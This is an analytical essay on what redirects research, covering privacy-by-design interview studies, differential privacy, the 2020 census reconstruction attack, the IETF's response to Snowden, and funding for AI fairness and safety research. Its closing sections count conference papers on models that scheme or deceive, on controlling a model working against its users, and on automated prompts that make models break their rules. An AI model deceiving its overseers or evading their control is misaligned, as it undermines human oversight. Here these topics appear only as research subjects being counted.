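### Product engineers before the law

For *Privacy by designers* (2017), Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 software designers between March 2013 and February 2014. Article 25 was still a proposal then, so the interviews provide a useful baseline. The designers had an average of 12 years' experience and worked on telephone networks, business systems, hospital records and other products.

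Most of the 27 participants took privacy to mean security, and talked about passwords and hackers. Only one mentioned data minimisation when defining privacy, and none mentioned a person's right to have wrong data corrected. Eleven could not recall ever having built a privacy solution. The other 16 described one each. Six of these were ordinary security measures, and seven were policies, such as rules about who could see which records. Only three were architectural, meaning that the structure of the system stops even its operators from violating users' privacy. Privacy by design requires this kind of change to the method, whereas a policy changes only procedure.

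Seventeen of the 27 designers said that handling privacy concerns was not their responsibility, and only six clearly accepted it. Their employers seemed to influence them more than their own opinions did. Seventeen described workplaces where the usual practice worked against privacy, sometimes despite an official policy in its favour. One said that the company ought to delete business data after a few years, then added: "We do not delete [data]. Ever." The designers were describing their own conduct to researchers interested in privacy, so Hadar and colleagues expect that it was actually worse.

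*Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2018) found a similar lack of responsibility and control among six senior engineers and heads of software groups. It also describes an earlier survey of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Nearly all said they would speak up if they disagreed with a decision about personal data, but three quarters said they would still carry it out, and only 12% said they would refuse. A norm debate that persuades engineers may therefore have little effect unless it also persuades their managers.

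Lack of support from managers is only part of the explanation. In *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems*, Senarath and Arachchilage (2018) gave developers a design task with no employer involved. They emailed 6,000 active programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 36 completed the task for a $15 voucher. Each designed a web service on which patients could consult doctors for a fee. Senarath and Arachchilage told participants to treat privacy as a requirement, but also suggested advertising and sharing data with insurers as sources of income, a conflict that real companies face.

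Twenty-two of the 36 designs encrypted data, 20 made some of it anonymous, and 18 set a date for deleting it. Sixteen developers left out anonymity altogether even though they knew privacy was the point of the exercise. One asked whether the service could still identify Polish immigrants with diseases if the data were anonymous, since that required surnames or ethnic backgrounds. Others thought that storing readable health data in a secure database did not affect privacy.

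The most common difficulty was verification, with fourteen participants unable to tell whether they had applied the principles correctly. Three quarters said they had minimised data, but many of them could not explain how. Ten said they had assessed the design's effect on privacy, but Senarath and Arachchilage judged that only two had done so successfully. Programmers cannot test whether a design respects its users the way they can test whether a payment goes through. Fewer than 1% of the invited programmers took part, so the percentages may not hold for the profession. But the volunteers were probably more interested than average, so their difficulties are probably not exaggerated.

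### Product engineers after May 2018

The clearest change since the law took force is that companies now employ privacy engineers. Samarin and colleagues note that a scholar wrote in 2010 that privacy engineers did not yet appear to exist. Between late 2023 and late 2024, they interviewed 27 people in the United States who called themselves privacy engineers. Half worked for organisations with at least 100,000 employees. The interviewees examined designs before launch, looked for ways a feature could expose people, and turned legal requirements into technical ones. American companies with European customers have to follow the European law, and American states have passed their own, so regulation probably created many of these jobs. Customer demand may have created others.

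Iwaya and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from 29 companies in nine countries, many of them outside Europe and North America. They found more awareness of privacy than earlier studies had, and attributed part of it to laws such as the European regulation. But companies still handled privacy project by project, without a system. Nearly everyone used encryption, as had all 27 of Hadar's designers, but other techniques were much less common. The two groups worked in different countries and jobs, so the comparison is rough.

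*From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, a 2026 study by Saha, Stäcker and colleagues, came closest to observing how the law affects code. They interviewed 15 developers in the EU and Britain about how they keep a product consistent with its privacy policy, the notice describing what happens to users' data. A company can do this by making the software obey the policy or by rewriting the policy to describe what the software does. Of the 12 kinds of activity the developers described, seven mainly affected the policy and five mainly affected the software. These counts don't measure how often each kind occurs, but they show how easily a duty to be transparent can lead companies to edit the policy rather than the software.

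Some developers changed what they built. One said the team looked for an alternative to an outside tool after lawyers warned against it. Another traced personal data through every part of a system for personnel departments until certain people could no longer be identified, and then had to prove this to the client in tests. The interviewees also described what Saha and colleagues call symbolic compliance, which is close to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling. One thought the company's privacy lawyers cared mainly about "protecting the business". Another felt alone with the problem because managers ordered a feature first and the developers then had to find someone in the legal department who could approve it.

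This lack of contact seems common. Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators because companies that consult experts still often fail to meet privacy requirements and regularly pay fines as a result.

The law has done less to reduce the data that companies collect. Zhang, Ebbers and Martin (2024), in *Implementing GDPR*, interviewed nine experts at seven companies six years after the regulation took effect. They reported that companies had become more cautious but were not collecting less. Nine interviews are too few to generalize to Europe, but a larger study also suggests that the law had a limited lasting effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, that more than 27,000 websites loaded for European visitors. The number fell by 15% in the week after the law took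 effect, but most of that drop had disappeared by the end of 2018.

Regulators have enforced Article 25 against large companies. In November 2022 the Irish authority fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €265 million for breaching it and ordered the company to change its practices. Facebook's tools for finding friends had let outsiders match phone numbers to profiles, and somebody had collected the details of more than 500 million users. But such fines punish designs that have already failed, and few of the companies the law covers receive one.

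Pallas, Koerner and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice*, think industry has still adopted relatively little of what privacy researchers have produced. They partly blame the wording of Article 25, which allows companies to weigh cost and the state of the art, so an advanced method that is expensive to integrate will seldom be compulsory. The same wording lets researchers change the duty indirectly. If someone publishes a cheap tool that works with ordinary databases, it becomes part of the state of the art, and companies will find it harder to justify ignoring it.

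The law mostly changed procedure for product engineers. Companies hired specialists, reviewed designs and asked for legal approval. Sometimes a review led a team to build something differently, but there is little sign that companies gave up products that depend on collecting personal data.

### How privacy became a mathematical problem

Researchers outside product teams went further, partly because people kept defeating older protections such as removing names. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released state employees' hospital records without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and identified the records of the governor, William Weld, by matching birth date, sex and postal code.

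In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a database can rebuild nearly all of it, even if each answer is a total that is harmless on its own. Protecting privacy therefore requires making the answers less accurate, and researchers could ask how much accuracy they had to give up for a given amount of privacy. To answer that, they needed a mathematical definition of privacy.

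Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith supplied one in 2006, and it became known as differential privacy. Their idea was to compare two databases that are identical except that one contains a particular person's record and the other doesn't. A method of publishing results protects that person if it would produce any given result with nearly the same probability from either database. Formally, a randomised method M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two such databases D and D′ and any set of results S,

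Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is zero the two probabilities are equal, so the results reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results but protects privacy less.

Suppose a health office wants to publish how many residents of a town have diabetes, and the true number is 130. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. The office sets the privacy parameter ε to 0.5 and adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the distribution, which sets how widely the noise spreads, is the largest change one person can make divided by ε, so it is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The office might publish 128 or 133, and 95% of the time its figure will be within 6 of the truth.

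The guarantee follows from the shape of the curve. The probability density of publishing a value x is ¼ × e^(−|x − 130|/2). If one resident with diabetes had been missing from the records, the density would have been ¼ × e^(−|x − 129|/2). The distances from x to 130 and to 129 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65. If a neighbour knows the health of everyone else in town and thinks there is a 50% chance that this resident has diabetes, any figure the office publishes can raise that probability to at most about 62%.

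| ε | Scale of the noise | Standard deviation | 95% of results fall within | Neighbour's greatest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.1 | 30 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 88% |

An error of 6 hardly matters for a town with 130 cases, but it would make the figure for a street with two cases useless. Repetition also weakens the protection. If the office answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and recover the true count almost exactly. The theory accounts for this by adding up the values of ε, so 100 answers at 0.5 make a total of 50. An organisation therefore has to set a total, called a privacy budget, and decide how to divide it among statistics.

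Dwork has said that conversations with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who studied privacy in public places, led her to look for a part of privacy she could work on mathematically. This is her own account, but it links an ethical debate to a researcher's choice of problem more directly than anything in the history of the genome project. Dwork was already an established cryptographer and would presumably have continued with other problems in cryptography otherwise. This is a change at the top level of the scale set out earlier. Yet the 2006 paper appeared four years before privacy commissioners endorsed privacy by design and twelve years before Article 25 took effect, so neither can have caused it.

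#### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one person, but not what an organisation collects, how long it keeps the data, or what it does with general conclusions. If a town's published figures show that diabetes is common there, an insurer can raise every resident's premiums without violating differential privacy. Nissenbaum's concerns about surveillance were much wider than the risk that differential privacy addresses.

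Google began using a version of differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple followed on its phones in 2016. In both systems the user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the company never receives the exact answer. That is an architectural change in the sense Hadar's group used, but it mostly let the companies gather statistics they would otherwise have hesitated to collect. It did not replace the exact records behind personalised advertising. In 2017 outside researchers who had reverse-engineered Apple's software calculated that the total privacy loss, ε, could reach 16 in a single day, which gives very little protection in the worst case. Apple disputed their reading.

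The people who suspected symbolism were therefore partly right about companies. But the definition itself was not empty, because outsiders could use it to calculate how weak Apple's promise was. The 36 developers in the design task had no comparable way to check their work.

### Noise in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau made the most ambitious use of differential privacy. Federal law has long forbidden the Bureau to publish data that could identify a particular person, and employees who disclose such data can go to prison. For the 2010 census, the Bureau protected people mainly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households in other places, and it kept the swapping rate secret.

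Between 2016 and 2019 a team under John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, tested whether this was enough. Its method, which follows from Dinur and Nissim's result, combines published tables to work out individual details that no single table gives. Suppose the tables for a block show three residents, one man and two women, with a mean age of 40 and a median age of 30. The women's mean age is 27. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 54, so the man is 66. Since the median is 30, one woman must be 30 and the other 24.

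The team treated billions of published figures as equations of this kind and had computers solve them, producing a list of 308 million reconstructed people, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. All five details were exactly right for 46% of the population, and for 71% if the age could be off by a year. The team then matched the list to commercial databases that contained names and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, about 17% of the population.

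The Census Bureau decided to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. It kept each state's total population exact, because those totals determine how many seats the state has in the House of Representatives, and added noise to nearly everything below that level. Staff and outside computer scientists had to do new research to work out how to add noise to counts for blocks, counties and states so that the parts still added up to the whole and no count was negative.

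Many census users objected. Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that the noise would distort its electoral districts, and lost. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the attack was less impressive than it looked, because a randomly invented person will often match a real resident of a large block by chance. The Bureau replied that chance matches occur for people who resemble their neighbours, while the reconstruction also exposed people who didn't, such as the only family of its race on a block. This is a good answer about who faces the risk, but Ruggles and Van Riper had a point about the headline figures, which don't separate inferences from the data from lucky guesses.

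After complaints about accuracy, the Census Bureau raised its privacy-loss budget, ε. The data that states use to draw electoral districts, published in August 2021, had a total ε of 19.61, up from 12.2 in a trial version released that spring. A single count released with an ε that high would have almost no protection. The Bureau divided the total among many tables and geographic levels, so each statistic received only a fraction of it, but the guarantee is weak for someone whom an attacker studies through all the tables at once. Outsiders can assess this weakness because the Bureau published ε. In December 2022 the Bureau announced that it would not use differential privacy for its large annual survey of American households for now, because the science was not ready.

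Neither the law nor the theory alone can explain the change of method. The duty of confidentiality was decades older. Britain's statistics office also has a legal duty to keep census answers confidential, and its experts knew the same theorems, but for the 2021 census it swapped records and made small adjustments to the tables instead of adopting differential privacy. Unlike the British office, the American Bureau had attacked and broken its own protections, and its chief scientist, Abowd, had helped to design an earlier product that used differential privacy, a 2008 map of where people live and work. Without him, the Bureau might have responded to the attack by swapping more records.

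### Mass surveillance as a technical attack

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed them in Vancouver that November. In the RFC Editor's *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who spoke at the meeting, recalls "the indignation in the room".

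The engineers turned their indignation into a technical rule. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014), in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, recorded the IETF's agreement that its standards should counter mass surveillance where possible. They defined an attack as behaviour that subverts the intentions of people communicating, without their agreement, so the attacker's motive doesn't matter. A spy agency, an advertising company and a criminal can all use the same equipment to read the same traffic, and a protocol cannot stop one and let the others through.

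"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) treats monitoring as a technical attack whatever its motive, which allowed people who disagreed about the NSA to agree on what to build. It did not ask people writing new standards to add a section about surveillance, which could easily have turned into paperwork. But they had to have a good answer if someone asked whether monitoring was relevant to their design and how they had dealt with it. Farrell and Tschofenig also acknowledged that the IETF cannot make anyone adopt its standards, and that network managers need to monitor some traffic to stop spam and find faults. The final round of discussion on the six-page text produced more than 1,000 emails.

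In the RFC Editor's collection, Stephen Farrell describes the work that followed. Browsers look up website addresses by sending queries to the domain name system, and anyone along the route used to be able to read them. Engineers had hardly considered the privacy of these queries before 2013, but the IETF went on to write two standards for encrypting them. It also revised TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. The new version, TLS 1.3, hides more of the opening exchange between browser and website, which had revealed information to observers. More than 90% of email between mail servers is now encrypted, whereas most of it was readable in 2013.

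Some developments on Farrell's list would have happened without the Snowden revelations. Work on TLS 1.3 began mainly because researchers had found a range of attacks on earlier versions, so a new version would have appeared anyway, though perhaps with less of the opening exchange hidden. Farrell also mentions Let's Encrypt, which has issued free certificates since 2015 so that any website can use encryption. Let's Encrypt reported that the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. But its founders had started the project in 2012 and incorporated its parent organisation in May 2013, just before the first Snowden story. Google also favoured encrypted sites in its search results from 2014, and its browser later labelled the others "not secure". The move to encrypt the web began before the revelations, which probably sped it up and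 brought money and volunteers.

The encrypted address queries are the best evidence of redirection. Farrell calls them a result of the revelations, and other working groups cited the 2014 document to justify further work on security. Engineers took up a problem they had neglected and recorded their reason at the time. But a proposal to encrypt a protocol that large networks use internally failed, because few people were interested and another solution was already in use.

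### Why researchers responded

Law did the least to start this research. No statute required Dwork's group to define privacy or the IETF to encrypt address queries, and some governments would have preferred the IETF to do less. Law mattered when the research was applied. It gave the Census Bureau a reason to treat the reconstruction, which might otherwise have been an interesting exercise, as a breach of duty, and it gave product companies a reason to hire privacy engineers.

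Every case had a shared norm, but it often had little effect for years. The IETF had published a defence of encryption in 1996 and a policy on wiretapping in 2000, but its standards still left a great deal of traffic readable. In the RFC Editor's collection, the internet policy researcher Farzaneh Badii attributes this to many engineers' belief that constant mass surveillance was too expensive to be practical. They already thought it was wrong but needed evidence that it was happening. Snowden's documents convinced network engineers, as the Bureau's own experiment convinced its statisticians. The timing fits demonstrated attacks better than it fits the other explanations.

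However, attacks alone are not enough to change what engineers build. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of some 50 million Facebook users without their consent. The case was widely publicised, but engineers interviewed afterwards still described companies that collected as much data as before. Farrell makes a similar complaint about the IETF's own members. In his view, much of the advertising industry's data collection fits the 2014 definition of an attack, but engineers have never been as annoyed about it as about NSA surveillance, and the companies responsible employ many of them. Encrypting traffic against the NSA cost those companies little and reassured their customers, while giving up the data would have deprived them of their main income.

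Intellectual appeal helps to explain which privacy problems researchers chose. Differential privacy gave theorists well-defined questions, such as how little noise a given set of statistics requires, and they rewarded the answers by their own standards. The 2006 paper that introduced it won the 2017 Gödel Prize, a top prize in theoretical computer science. Samarin and colleagues interviewed 27 privacy engineers, and almost all said the field's novelty had attracted them, while only several mentioned moral reasons.

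Researchers' preference for appealing problems also left gaps. Pallas and colleagues complain that researchers concentrate on "ever-new anonymization and security techniques" and neglect other legal duties. For example, companies may use data only for the purpose for which they collected it, but few ordinary databases can enforce that limit. This problem is less elegant because it depends on how companies work, and a solution that an employee could get around will not impress a cryptographer. Pallas and colleagues argue that such a solution would often do more good than a perfect one that nobody installs.

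The general idea of privacy redirected some researchers, beginning with Chaum, long before regulators wrote it into principles. The privacy by design campaign had a smaller effect. It led to a new profession, more careful reviews and a large body of research into why engineers find the principle hard to follow. Without the campaign, differential privacy and the encrypted web would probably look much the same today, but fewer companies would employ someone to ask whether they need the data.

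## Do responsible AI funding calls and campaigns change what researchers study?

Theorists took up differential privacy because it gave them good problems, and they didn't need extra money to do it. A funder that issues a call for responsible AI research has a harder task, because it hopes money will persuade researchers to study a topic that many of them would not have chosen.

### The price of moving a scientist

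The most careful estimate of what it costs to redirect scientists comes from biomedicine. The NIH gives most of its grants to scientists who propose their own topics, but it also issues calls that name a topic and set money aside for it. Myers studied which scientists answered these calls. In Myers's model, scientists weigh the money on offer and their chance of winning it against the difficulty of changing topics, which grows with the distance between the call and their current work.

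To measure the distance, Myers used a formula that the US National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles, and applied it to the text of each call and the scientist's earlier papers. Two texts are similar if they share terms, and rare terms count for more. Leaving out some adjustments, the score for texts a and b is

similarity(a, b) = Σ λ(a) × λ(b) ÷ f,

summed over all terms. Here λ grows with the number of times a term appears in each text, and f is how common the term is across all papers. A shared term that occurs in one paper in 10,000 therefore counts 100 times as much as one that occurs in one paper in 100. Two papers that both mention cells may have nothing else in common, but two that both mention the Zika virus probably come from neighbouring laboratories.

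Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money, but their similarity to the call mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers measures how much more funding scientists need to move further from their previous work. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, the average next project would be something like a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer to the old work would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys. Myers estimates that the virologist would need about four times the expected funding to find the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue trial, even though both involve vaccines,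 viruses and the same animals.

The fourfold figure first appeared in the 2018 working paper, where Myers put the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about a third of a million dollars. The abstract of the 2020 article mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", but Myers repeats the fourfold figure in the online appendix. In 2018 Myers thought that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal, but by 2020 had concluded that calls might more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

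Changing research topics is difficult partly because of equipment, since a single laboratory instrument can cost more than $100,000. Scientists also need specialised knowledge and are attached to their own questions. Switching is probably easier in AI, because a machine-learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code, but the need for specialised knowledge and the attachment to existing questions are still obstacles.

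Campaigners can influence what funding calls ask for. Members of Congress attach requests for research on particular diseases to the NIH's annual budget, and their staff follow up by phone. Hegde and Sampat, cited by Myers, found that these diseases often appear in the calls and that lobbying by patient advocates largely explains which ones Congress mentions. But the NIH seldom writes a call about a single subject. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included the request for a vaccine in a broader call covering many dangerous germs.

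### Do calls convert researchers or find them?

Myers measured who applies but did not track what happens to their research afterwards. Four studies of other funders followed scientists through their publications, with conflicting results.

The most encouraging evidence for funders comes from American energy research. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who won grants with similar scientists who did not. After the grant, the winners' papers moved closer to its topic. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, an energy agency that seeks out people new to the field, and smaller under the National Science Foundation's (NSF) general calls.

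Comparing grant winners with non-winners can't rule out that the winners were already moving towards the topic. A better comparison is with people who applied for the money and didn't get it. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) make this comparison using rejected applicants to a Swedish foundation's calls. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than comparable scientists who never applied, but rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as those who were funded.

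There are two possible explanations for this. The applicants may already have been moving toward the topic, in which case the call redirected nobody. Or applying may have redirected even those who were not funded, since a scientist who has spent two months reading up on a subject, recruiting partners and designing experiments may carry on without the grant. Mancuso and Broström say that they have not definitively separated the two. Either way, the money itself seems to have had less effect than funders might think.

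Any shift may also be temporary. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched British scientists on grants whose aims the funder had proposed with scientists who had proposed their own, 10,475 people in all. The first group changed topics more during the grants, but both groups tended to return to their earlier topics after the funding ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, found no clear evidence that targeted funding caused larger shifts than ordinary funding. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a distinct focus, but the rest of the same scientists' work changed much less, so a funder that counted only the papers from its own grants would have overestimated the effect.

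### Fairness in AI, with Amazon's money

The NSF and Amazon announced their Fairness in AI program in 2019. According to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, each put in about $10 million over three years, and the program had funded 21 projects after two years. Brookings estimates that the NSF was spending $100 to $150 million a year on fundamental AI research at the time, so its contribution of about $3.3 million a year was 2 or 3% of that.

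The projects were technical and empirical. One team asked members of the public which kind of fairness they wanted in a program that advises judges on bail. Respondents slightly preferred a program that wrongly keeps equal shares of Black and white defendants in jail to one that is equally accurate for both groups. COMPAS, a well-known program of this kind, had instead been equally accurate for both groups. Another team tested whether ordinary users could audit an online system together by pooling records of how it had treated each of them. Others studied bias in prosecutors' decisions and how to measure how well language software works in languages other than English.

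Critics objected to Amazon's involvement. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of public research and weakening that research as a counterweight to the company's own. Brookings disagrees, noting that Amazon had no part in choosing the projects, that grantees could decline its engineers' help, and that none of the grantees it contacted had concerns about the selection. These are good answers to the charge that Amazon chose the projects, but grantees seldom complain about their funder, and Brookings discloses that the NSF and Amazon are among its donors.

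But the wording of a call matters as much as the selection. This call sought AI systems that people would "readily" accept, which is also what a seller of AI systems wants. A researcher who answers it will ask how to make a bail program fair and is less likely to ask whether courts should use one. The crowd audits are a counterexample, since they could embarrass any large company, including Amazon.

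It is unclear how many researchers the program redirected. At the price Myers found, its $6.7 million a year would have persuaded about five established scientists to take that one small step, yet it supported more than four times as many projects within two years. Computer scientists may be cheaper to redirect, but many of the winners probably already worked on fairness or something close to it. As an example of influence on products, Brookings cites a fairness measure by Sandra Wachter of Oxford and her co-authors that Amazon built into its cloud service, but doesn't say that the program paid for it.

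The program had no protection like ELSI's 5% rule, and it then ended as a separate program. An NSF official told Brookings that its mission would pass to the general computer science directorate, without its own budget line. Brookings warned that nobody would be able to see how much the NSF was spending on fairness.

### Safety calls and the reversal of 2025

Funders turned to AI safety in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Safety research here means work on capable systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, that people misuse, or that nobody can control. The main public funding calls were about as large as the fairness program.

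| Call | Opened | Funders | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | 2019 | NSF, Amazon | $20 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Early 2023 | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | $20 million |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | OpenAI, Eric Schmidt | $10 million |
| Technical AI safety | February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million at first, £27 million by early 2026 |

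OpenAI's call is the closest of these to the ARPA-E model, because OpenAI told researchers they needed no earlier experience with alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its makers intend. The team behind the call broke up in May 2024, five months after the announcement. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had supported AI safety for years, divided its 2025 call into 21 areas, which made it easier for researchers to find one near their own work and so shortened what Myers calls the distance.

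The US government turned away from funding fairness research in 2025. In January President Trump ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programs. In March *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of its partners in AI safety research. In April the NSF published new priorities and began cancelling grants that did not match them, particularly those on diversity and misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand within weeks, though courts later restored some. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, called for NIST to remove diversity from its guidance on managing AI risks, but it also called for new federal research on interpretability, control and robustness, which are AI safety topics.

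According to Brookings, the NSF provides 87% of federal funding for basic computer science, so an academic who loses its support has few other federal agencies to ask. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, August 2026) reported that scientists in many fields were shrinking their laboratories or looking for money outside government. For computer scientists, the richest private source is the technology industry, whose products fairness researchers examine.

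Companies fund a good deal of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and charitable funders still supported about half of all papers from 2018 to 2022. Acknowledgements miss much of industry's support because papers need not list an author's employer as a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

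### What the conferences published

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) makes it possible to see whether any of this affected the literature. Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language software and three cover the ethics of computing. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note.

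AI ethics here means work on harms to people, such as discrimination and privacy loss. Silva found 4,226 such papers and 2,182 on safety.

| Conference year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Ethics started with a much larger share of papers than safety, and that share changed little. It was 4.6% in 2020, averaged 6.4% over the next four years and was 6.0% in 2025, when safety overtook it. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers still grew, from 318 to 1,213.

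People who work on AI ethics have long complained that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. The count of conference papers gives it little support so far. At the seven general and language conferences, ethics made up about 4.1% of papers over the whole period and 4.2% in 2025, so safety did not displace it. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, but nobody can check this.

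The count also shows no effect of the federal reversal. Most papers in the 2025 proceedings came from projects that began before the cancellations, and some of the later projects had other funding. If the reversal reduced fairness research, the effect should begin to appear in the 2026 proceedings, which Silva left out because several conferences had not yet published theirs.

#### How far to trust the count

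Silva had a second language model, from another company, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety in 98% of cases, but agreed less on whether the concern was central to the paper. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, that second judgement scored 0.46, although a measure less sensitive to lopsided samples gave 0.79. When the models disagreed, one of the study's authors decided, siding with the first model in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models made. The classification is based on abstracts, and the corpus excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety work first appears.

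The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva took a narrow definition from the safety policies of the leading AI companies. Roytburg and Miller, who sorted 6,442 papers from an overlapping set of conferences, also counted work on robustness and explanation as safety. Under their broader definition, the two fields are almost equal in size over the whole period, with 2,874 papers on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone. Silva found that only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller classified as safety counted as safety in Silva's own first screening.

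The narrow definition also makes the rise steeper for a reason unrelated to researchers' priorities. Silva classifies a paper on tricking an image-recognition program as reliability research, but a paper on tricking a chatbot as safety research. A researcher who wrote the first in 2020 and the second in 2025 would count as a new safety researcher, though the question and much of the method may be the same. Some of the growth therefore comes from an existing specialty moving to a new target.

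### Why safety research grew

The number of papers increased 38-fold, which is too much for the definitions alone to explain. Four explanations are plausible, and their timing and the content of the papers help to separate them.

Funding is the easiest influence to test. Authors submitted the papers in the 2024 proceedings between about August 2023 and June 2024, and those in the 2025 proceedings about a year later. The British call and most of Open Philanthropy's $40 million came too late to pay for either set. That leaves the $30 million from the NSF and OpenAI safety calls. If a doctoral student costs around $100,000 a year and publishes one or two papers a year, $30 million would fund 300 to 600 papers, and the grantees had not spent all of it by 2025. The conferences accepted 1,862 safety papers in those two years, so funding calls can explain part of the rise but not most of it. Funding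 as a whole may explain more, because outside these calls philanthropists also made direct grants and paid for training courses for newcomers.

Growth in AI safety research matches the timing of campaigns better than that of funding calls. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The number of safety papers more than tripled the next year.

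The papers, however, are mostly about something else. Silva found only 28 on the dangers that the campaigners had stressed:

- 14 on models that scheme or deceive;
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities;
- 2 on controlling a model that may be working against its users;
- 1 on biological weapons.

They make up 1.3% of the safety total. Theoretical work on how an ideal agent should reason, which some of the earliest safety advocates favoured, rose from about 6 papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. More than a third of the safety abstracts mention no harm. Company researchers publish much of their work on scheming and control outside conferences, so the true total is higher. Even so, if a moral campaign had won over the field, there should be more signs of it in the field's papers.

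Most of the papers cover three topics: 761 are about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), 422 are about red-teaming (attacking a system to find out how it fails), and 398 are about alignment training (teaching a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones).

Company demand explains the last two well. A business that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and resist users' attempts to get around its rules. Work on attacking and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as chatbots became products. But the research being useful to companies does not show that they caused it. Direct company funding, as Gnewuch and Ruas measured it, had stopped growing before the rise began, and their data end in 2022. Companies probably influenced the research through hiring instead, since a student who has published on alignment training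 is attractive to employers.

The remaining explanation is that researchers gained models they could study. From 2023, Meta and others released language models whose weights anyone could download, so a university group could take a capable model apart, retrain it or attack it without restriction. In Silva's count, 38% of safety papers analyse the inside of a model and 21% design attacks. Hardly any of this was possible in 2020 for a group outside the companies. New techniques also appeared, including cheaper ways to train a model on people's preferences and automatic methods for writing prompts that make a model break its rules. Nearly 94% of the papers measure success with automated scores, so they suit a field used to benchmarks. Hooker's "hardware lottery" describes the same effect with chips, where research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware.

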